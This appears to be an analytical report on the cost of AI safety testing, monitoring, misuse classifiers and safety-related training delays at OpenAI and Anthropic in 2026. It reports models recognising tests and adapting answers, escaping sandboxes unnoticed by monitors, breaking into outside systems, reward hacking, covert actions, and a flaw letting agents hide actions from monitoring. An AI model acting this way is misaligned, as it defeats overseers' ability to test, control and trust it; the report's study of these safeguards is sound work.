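Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints during a 100-day training run, and each test takes three days. If training stops for every test, the run takes 130 days. If training continues during the tests, they add no time unless one finds a problem, in which case the developer may have to discard up to three days of work. But a dangerous model could continue training for three days before anyone noticed. Cutting each test to one day would reduce the total delay to ten days if training stops for tests, and would reduce the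 time a dangerous model could train unnoticed to one day if training continues.

### Models that recognise tests

Cheap tests are less informative than they used to be, partly because recent models have more evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that they are being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly recognise tests and may give the answers that testers want. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test, so testers have to put more effort into making simulations convincing. OpenAI uses monitoring and auditing agents in addition to fixed tests.

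Evaluation awareness can increase the number of runs needed as well as the cost of each one. Suppose a model would misbehave in a fraction p of real cases but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction w of the tests, the failure rate that testers see is only (1 − w)p. The number of clean runs needed to rule out the real failure rate rises from about 3/p to

3/((1 − w)p).

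For a failure rate of one in 1,000, a tester would normally need about 3,000 clean runs. If the model recognised half the tests, close to the share of Apollo's samples in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, the tester would need 6,000 runs, and if it recognised 90%, 30,000. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. If it recognises exactly the situations in which it would otherwise misbehave, no number of runs will reveal the problem.

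Saturated tests, on which most models score close to the maximum, have a similar effect. A question with a 95% pass rate gives less than a fifth as much information as one with a 50% pass rate. Axios reported that Cisco recently built its own benchmark for security models because existing benchmarks couldn't measure the models' abilities well enough. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, also suspected that scores near 95% might mean companies were training on the benchmarks.

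Testers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it recognised a test, cheated or had a harmful aim, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. Some were weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

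One measure was the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing down its working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified information out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI didn't measure how often models do this in ordinary use.

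AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, the model refused to try in 64% of runs and escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, or about 16% of all runs. Earlier models escaped unnoticed in less than 15% of their attempts. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions, but a cheap automated check that looks only at actions now misses more escapes than it did with earlier models.

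Testing dangerous models safely can also cause delays that a shorter question set would not reduce. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after agents with internet access acted against real people during a test, an incident it reported in August 2026. It was able to resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design.

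### What developers do with the time they save

A developer that can test a model faster might release it sooner, release models more often or run more tests. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework points towards more frequent releases, because OpenAI wanted "scalable evaluations" to keep up with them. These evaluations are mostly automated tests that OpenAI can run often. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, contrasts these tests with the more rigorous "deep dives" that OpenAI planned to do less often.

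AINews explains that model updates had become more frequent and relied less on major new training runs. In OpenAI's account, the faster release schedule created the need for cheaper tests. Cheaper tests may in turn have made that schedule easier to keep. For example, a lab that releases four models a year and tests each for three weeks spends 12 weeks a year on testing. If it instead releases 12 models and tests each for one week, the total stays the same, but experts have a third as long to study each model.

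When OpenAI defended its shorter testing periods in April 2025, it gave the clearest public case of a developer linking faster tests to a faster schedule. This fits the race models in which labs use some of their safety gains to move faster, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what its schedule would have been without the automated tests.

Testers have also used efficiency gains to run more tests, as Apollo did with its 30,000 runs on Astra. Pilditch recommends using the computing power saved on easy measurements to study rare events and tasks at the limit of a model's ability. A developer that followed this advice might not test any faster, but it would be less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

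## What safeguards and safety training cost

Testing a model eventually ends, but other safety measures use a developer's resources for as long as it uses the model. Safety training can make the model less capable, safeguards use computing power whenever it runs, and the people who build and operate them have less time to work on the next model. Published experiments suggest that good safety training now reduces capability only slightly, at least in small models, and that filters against misuse now need very little computing power. Monitoring a lab's own AI agents still requires a lot. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

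### Lost capability, from InstructGPT to GPT-4

The best-known early measurement of performance lost to safety training comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to give answers that people preferred. The new model, InstructGPT, did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team called this loss an alignment tax.

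The team reduced the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training, on ordinary text, into the reinforcement learning that taught the model to follow instructions. Scores improved on all the affected tests, and people liked the answers just as much. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on a test of common sense, but still lower on translation and two reading tests. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting away from GPT-3 was simpler but worked less well, because it made the answers less popular and never fully restored the reading scores.

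Training the largest InstructGPT this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3 itself, or under 2%.

Larger models seemed to lose less. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that similar training hurt Anthropic's small models on standard tests but left its two largest about as good as before or better. GPT-4's average exam score was 73.7% before this stage and 74.0% after it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). However, GPT-4 became worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right, which exam scores don't measure.

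These experiments can't isolate the cost of safety, because the same training also taught the models to be helpful. A lab would have done most of that training anyway to have a product to sell.

### The "safety tax" on reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating that cost in *Safety Tax*. They studied an open model with 32 billion parameters that had been trained to reason at length. That training had made the model much better at mathematics and science, but also much more willing to answer harmful requests. They then safety-trained the model separately on two datasets. SafeChain contained safe answers with full reasoning, and DirectRefusal contained refusals with hardly any reasoning.

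| Model | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA (science) | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than it had before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered scores by only 7 points on average, about a third of what the reasoning training had added, but the model still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time. The individual scores are rough. AIME has only 30 questions, so a drop from 40% to 30% is three more wrong answers.

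Better data removed most of the loss in later experiments. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built *STAR-1*, a set of 1,000 examples in which the reasoning refers to written safety policies. Training on it raised the safety scores of several reasoning models by an average of 40% and lowered their reasoning scores by an average of 1.1%. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) used safe answers written by a reasoning model to keep the safety training close to how such models already reason.

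Changing the training method also helped. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) allowed safety training to make only a small, restricted kind of change to the network. Their models became about as safe as models trained without this restriction and kept their reasoning ability.

The 31-point loss from DirectRefusal therefore seems to have come mainly from crude data and methods. If a lab's models gain 20 points a year on some test, a 1.1-point loss sets the lab back about three weeks on that test, while a 31-point loss sets it back more than a year and a half.

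Frontier models could lose more or less than this. The researchers worked with small open models and added the safety training at the end, whereas frontier developers can mix it in throughout post-training. The researchers' safety tests were also mostly harmful requests that a model should refuse. Teaching an agent not to cheat or exceed its authority during a week of programming is a different problem. Safety and capability can improve together there, because customers also don't want an agent that fakes its results.

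A lab can also lose capability by giving up a technique. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of readable text. Neuralese might make a model more capable, but people couldn't read its reasoning to check for bad intentions. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) measures a milder version of this tradeoff at OpenAI. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. The developer then uses more computing power instead of losing capability, much as in Leike's way of measuring the performance tax.

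### What monitoring takes from a lab's computing power

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI greatly expanded the monitoring of its own research. Small detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and says the share varies a lot between kinds of work. Inference is the computing that produces a model's output, as opposed to the computing that changes the model during training.

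The cost to the whole lab depends on how much of its computing OpenAI monitors, which it hasn't disclosed. Let f be the monitored share of the original workload, and let r be the overhead on that share. Monitoring then adds fr to the workload. If the lab can't get more chips, it has to fit a workload of 1 + fr into a budget of 1, so the useful work it gives up is

fr/(1 + fr).

With r = 20%, the results are:

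| Share of computing monitored | Overhead on the original workload | Useful work lost on a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2.0% |
| 25% | 5% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 16.7% |

If OpenAI monitors half of its computing, it can do about 9% less work with the same chips. A lab that monitored all of its computing would use a sixth of its chips for monitoring, which is less than the fifth of a computing cluster that eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) gives as the overhead.

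In practice, the share of computing that is monitored must be well below 100%. Pretraining, for example, mostly involves no output to monitor. Reinforcement learning includes both inference, when the model attempts tasks, and updates to the model afterwards. If attempts use 70% of a run's computing and OpenAI monitors all of them, the run needs 14% more computing, not 20%.

But the share is likely to rise as models improve. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it suspected in August that Astra had Critical cyber ability, it extended the requirement to everything Astra does with tools. With each generation, more of the lab's models reach Sol's level, and researchers give more of their work to agents that use tools, so the total overhead could grow even if the 20% rate doesn't.

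A lab that loses 9% of its useful computing power to monitoring may fall behind by a fixed amount of time rather than become 9% slower. If its computing power doubles every year, it takes about 50 days to grow by the 10% that monitoring uses, so the lab runs about seven weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. That delay stays the same as long as the overhead stays at 10%. By contrast, a blocking test adds a new wait to every development cycle.

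OpenAI bears this cost mainly in research. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, and eWeek reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost directly to customers. This cost is therefore more relevant to the pace of development than the cost of filtering customers' requests, which mostly affects profit.

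### How misuse classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic's misuse classifiers are the clearest example of research making a safeguard cheaper. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, mainly about chemical and biological weapons, and had a language model generate many examples of each. They then trained two classifiers on these examples, one to check what users ask and one to check the model's answer as it is written.

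The finished version used 23.7% more computing power than running the model alone. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an automated test with 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, the unprotected model answered 86% of them and the protected model answered 4.4%.

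The strongest test of the method used an earlier prototype, which red-teamers attacked for over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version that needed less compute and was less strict to the public for a week. Four participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 2025 figures for robustness and cost therefore don't all come from the same system.

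A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that checks each answer together with the question, because attackers had learned to split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Checking both together takes more computing, so the team added a first stage that needs little. It reads the model's internal activity and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier, so most conversations never reach the second stage.

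| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
| Human red-teaming | Universal jailbreak found in the public challenge | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours |

Red-teamers found one serious weakness in the 2026 version. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute, but that is relative to a compute-heavy intermediate version. Compared with the 2025 classifiers, the overhead fell about 24-fold. With a fixed number of chips, the 2025 version would have cut the number of requests Anthropic could serve by 19%, while the 2026 version cuts it by about 1%.

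In Larsen and Dean's illustrative division of a lab's computing, serving customers takes 19% and misuse classifiers take 4%. The classifiers therefore add 21% to the computing used to serve customers, which is close to the 2025 overhead. At the 2026 rate, the classifiers would take about 0.2% of the lab's computing.

OpenAI may find it harder to make its monitoring 24 times cheaper. Its system already has a cheap first stage that reads internal activity, so the 20% figure probably includes much of the saving Anthropic got from that idea. The investigators also look for a wider range of problems. Developers can train a classifier on thousands of examples of dangerous chemistry answers, but an agent can sabotage a project in ways nobody has anticipated.

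Cheaper classifiers can still reduce the capability customers get. Anthropic expected the cyber classifiers on Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, to intervene 85% less often than those on Claude Fable 5. When they intervene, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can take over the request, so the customer may get a weaker answer instead of none. Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also intervene less.

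### How Anthropic divides its computing

In September 2026, Anthropic published a rare figure for the share of its computing that goes to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July. AI-driven research, another category that Anthropic tracks, took about 12%.

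The 6% is a share of Anthropic's research computing, not its total computing. If research took 68% of all computing, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, safety work would take about 4% of the total.

If Anthropic abandoned this work and moved all the computing power it uses to capability research, capability research would have 6.4% more. That is about a month's growth if computing power doubles every year. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some safety research also makes models more useful.

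But the figure is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A hundred researchers reading transcripts might use less computing than one experiment on a new training method. The figure also covers only one week, ending four days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, so it may not be typical. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

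The share also depends on what counts as safety. Suppose a lab improves the system that scores its models' work, so that models can no longer get high scores by cheating. The models become more honest and better at their tasks. Larsen and Dean would count this as capability research, because their definition includes any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much as capability work than too little, because a company under pressure to slow down could relabel its capability research as safety. A lab that reported 6% under a looser definition of safety might report much less under these stricter ones.

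Even so, computing is easier to check than effort. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and track these measurements. One week of data from one company can't show whether safety's share of computing rises as models become more dangerous, but regular figures from several labs would.

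### Staff time

Developers publish much less about the staff time that safeguards take. OpenAI said in August that securing its research systems had required "substantial engineering work" and had caused great cost and delays to frontier research. Its engineers had to assess separately whether each kind of work could safely resume, and they moved safety and alignment research to the new secure systems first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

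Some of that engineering only has to be done once, but people also have to respond to alarms as they occur. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A false alarm that takes an hour to resolve therefore interrupts the monitored work as well as the staff.

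Automation can greatly reduce the need for human reviewers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most serious go to people. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours a week, the work of about 625 full-time staff, while reviewing 50 takes 12.5 hours. This is safe only if the automated checks rank the transcripts well, because nobody reads the rest.

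A separate system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August 2026, it blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Even if every block had been a mistake, the blocks would have interrupted only a tiny share of the agents' work.

AI agents might also take over much of the work on safeguards. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Using agents would free up staff, but it would take more computing power, and the lab would have to monitor those agents too. At OpenAI, agents that used tools for safety work would carry the same computing overhead of about 20%.

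### Whether alignment training carries over

A developer could avoid some of these costs if it could train a model once and trust it to behave well everywhere. If training works only in situations like those in the training data, the developer has to pay them again for each new use of the model.

*Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in May 2026, gives some grounds for hope. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested how the models themselves behaved in fictional dilemmas. Misbehaviour fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

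They also tried the more obvious method of training the models on cases like those in the test. This improved the models' test scores but not their behaviour in separate audits. A developer that relied on the test alone could have paid for this training and wrongly concluded that the model was safer in general.

Anthropic's later experience has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found that particular kinds of training carried over to particular tests, while Lindsey describes what often happens across Anthropic's work.

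Earlier experiments showed a similar mixture. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then begun to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary safety training in a chat format made the models behave well in chats, but they still misbehaved as agents. More varied safety training helped. So did a change to the instructions that took very little work. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still learned to cheat but didn't become misaligned more generally.

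Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against acting covertly. In tests unlike the training situations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this explained part of the improvement. Some serious failures remained.

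Safety training that carries over to new situations would save a lot of money, but a developer has to check that it does by testing the model in situations it wasn't trained for. The tests also have to be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests. Better alignment training may therefore reduce spending on training and safeguards sooner than spending on tests.

### Known safeguards and new thresholds

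The fall in classifier costs shows how quickly research can make an existing safeguard cheaper. When a model reaches a new capability threshold, the developer may need a safeguard that nobody has built yet.

Suppose each new threshold requires a new safeguard that initially adds c to a lab's computing costs. By the time the lab reaches the next threshold, research has reduced the cost of every older safeguard to a fraction k of what it was. After many thresholds, the total overhead approaches

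c + ck + ck² + … = c/(1 − k).

If c is 20% and each safeguard's overhead halves between thresholds, the total levels off at 40%. If each safeguard's overhead falls to a tenth, the total levels off at about 22%. Without research to reduce the overhead of existing safeguards, the total rises by another 20 points at every threshold. This research can therefore keep the total from growing without limit, but it can't bring it below 20%, because the newest safeguard always adds that much. To get below 20%, researchers have to reduce a safeguard's overhead before a model needs it.

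Anthropic came close to this with its first classifiers. It published them in January 2025 and used them in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 and couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping with biological and chemical weapons. The classifiers were still expensive to run, but Anthropic didn't have to hold back a finished model while it invented them.

OpenAI was less prepared for Astra. When it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, it was still introducing isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model and tighter limits on Astra's access to networks and tools. Most of these measures are common in ordinary computer security, so OpenAI knew roughly what to build, but it still had to apply them across a large research operation while it was developing the model.

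For alignment, developers don't yet know what a sufficient safeguard would be. Ideally, the documents that OpenAI wants before frontier training continues would be safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use them, but OpenAI describes full safety cases for AI as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. Nobody yet knows how to write one, so a lab can't estimate how much it would slow development, as it can for a 1% classifier or a 20% monitor. If a standard requires a full safety case before training continues, the delay could last until researchers work out how to write one.

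## Training runs and releases that were delayed for safety

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced at least eight delays to training or releases that they attributed to safety. The shortest lasted about a week, and the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run will last at least six weeks. In most cases the developer was securing its systems or building a safeguard, so faster tests would not have shortened the delay much.

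### GPT-4 and the first Claude

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, about 30 weeks later. The company said it had spent more than six months making the model safer and better aligned. That work included months of outside testing, but also post-training that made GPT-4 more useful to customers, which OpenAI would have done anyway. Safety work alone therefore delayed the release by less than 30 weeks, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less.

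Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. It released Claude to the public between nine months and a year later, on the same day as GPT-4. Anthropic waited because it didn't want to speed up the race between developers, not because the model had failed a test. In March 2023, it said that the gap between Claude and the best public models had become smaller. Its researchers could use the model during the delay, so waiting hurt Anthropic's ability to win customers more than it slowed research.

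### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI's delays in 2026 began in July, after models broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. The company immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them run code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly. Some of the other work had to wait for more secure systems.

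OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It used the pause to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend the monitoring that adds about a fifth to the computing power used by the monitored work. Smaller training runs, other research, and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

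Some work stopped for longer than two weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because the company wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs and whether its safeguards worked first. OpenAI gave no start date. It began training a newer internal model on 28 August, but it is unclear whether this was the delayed run.

OpenAI said the stricter security caused "great cost and delays" but gave no figure for either. Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, had told security specialists at the Black Hat conference that OpenAI was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Dalton spoke almost two weeks before the company announced the pause, which makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the slowdown for publicity.

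### Four weeks between Astra's limits and its launch

On the night of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, so it paused all internal work with the model that didn't meet its new security requirements. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government that it planned to delay Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of its cyber ability.

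OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), 27 days after it announced the limits on 7 August. The launch was phased (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Business customers and subscribers to the Pro plans started getting Astra a day later (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) put the rollout to paying users and software developers at about a week. Some of them therefore got the model nearly five weeks after the limits were announced.

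The delay itself is harder to measure, because Axios described the release date as unclear even before the limits. The delay was probably shorter than 27 days, because OpenAI was still running its main cyber tests in the first week of August and would have needed some time to prepare a launch anyway. However, the pauses after the July break-in may already have slowed Astra before 7 August, and the 27 days do not include that time.

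It isn't clear whether testing or safeguards delayed Astra's release. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and launched it two days later, which suggests that testing may have been the last step. But the company had been tightening its security since early August on the assumption that Astra would reach that level. If that work finished at about the same time as the tests, faster testing would not have made the launch earlier.

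### The September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the network filtering of its training environment and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and people received it three minutes later, according to Lü. OpenAI regarded the incident as less serious than the one in July, but on 25 September it announced that it had paused training, evaluation and any tool use of its latest models. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept running.

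Accounts differ slightly on the cause of the pause. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the separate escape on 20 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the escape to 2 September, probably by mistake, since both TechSpot and Lü give the 20th.

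Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted at least six days, counting from the announcement, and at most 11, counting from the incident. OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much of the web relies on.

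OpenAI also decided not to restart the run in which the escape happened, and planned a new run with more alignment training instead. If the old run had been going for three weeks, for example, OpenAI would have lost those three weeks as well as the time spent paused, apart from whatever its researchers had learned.

The September pause and the two-week pause in the summer total 20 to 25 days. If OpenAI had no other pauses in 2026, it lost 5% to 7% of the year's reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. This estimate leaves out the discarded run, the hold on the largest run, and the work that waited for secure systems, but it also overstates the loss by treating the pauses as idle time.

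Condon reported that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. The security work was still unfinished in October, when the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

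### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its tests

On 28 September, during the training pause, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model was more persistent at completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed it.

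Customers kept using GPT-6 Astra until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between a few days and about nine weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on the exact dates. GPT-6.2 may have been better than GPT-6.1, in which case part of the wait went into ordinary improvement.

This is the clearest recent example of a developer delaying a model because it failed a safety evaluation. With a faster test, OpenAI could have found the failure and started repairs sooner, but the model would have been no safer, and OpenAI would still have had to train and test a replacement.

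### Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning

Anthropic announced a pause of its own around 1 September. Two incidents had come to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that, after the incidents came to light, the company paused reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks in environments it considered higher-risk. Anthropic also temporarily stopped its internal cyber evaluations.

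Anthropic used the pause to build a classifier that monitors a model's actions in its test environment. If the model seems to be trying to escape or exploit the environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

A model that loses points whenever the classifier catches it may learn to avoid being caught, so Anthropic modified the version it used in training to remove that incentive. By the time Anthropic announced the pause, most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others needed an updated classifier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 later in September.

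The company had also been moving staff to security since April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, and that each team had to meet security goals before its members could return to their old work. Product teams stopped developing new features, which held back Anthropic's products but did not directly slow its model development. Anthropic also gave some pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, which is more likely to have slowed the next model.

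### Anthropic delays its next pretraining run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer delay, this time with no incident to explain it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should slow down enough to build AI safely. He said Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted time to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and to improve the models' alignment.

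Anthropic will extend the delay if its progress by January isn't good enough, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the models Anthropic already sells remain available.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be substantial if a new pretrained generation normally took 26 weeks and nothing else made models better. In that simple model, six extra weeks would lengthen the cycle to 32 weeks and slow the pace of that generation by 6/32, or 19%.

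The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the project's model, the delay would put back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is shorter than the delay because Anthropic has delayed a training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods and use them in the January run.

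Both calculations depend on assumptions that nobody has tested. The AI Futures Project's calculation is more realistic about research that continues during a delay. But Anthropic's researchers will get the next model later, and if they rely heavily on models, the delay could set them back by more than a few days.

### Held releases, and 14 days without the newest model

Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some new frontier models to improve its misuse classifiers first. Constantin does not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. Pretraining, internal research and use by selected partners could all continue during these delays.

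Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after an alignment review, but did not release a model of similar ability to the public until 9 June, 15 weeks later. That model, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards. According to Anthropic, a small number of trusted partners got the same model without some of those safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release. Safeguards account for only part of the 15 weeks, since Anthropic also had to finish a newer model.

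Anthropic has also set itself a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the rule as experimental, and Amodei said the wait might become longer.

The cost of the wait depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose it would make research faster by a fraction g compared with the old one. Researchers could then do 14 days' work in 14/(1 + g) days, so the time they lose by waiting is

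14 − 14/(1 + g) = 14g/(1 + g) days.

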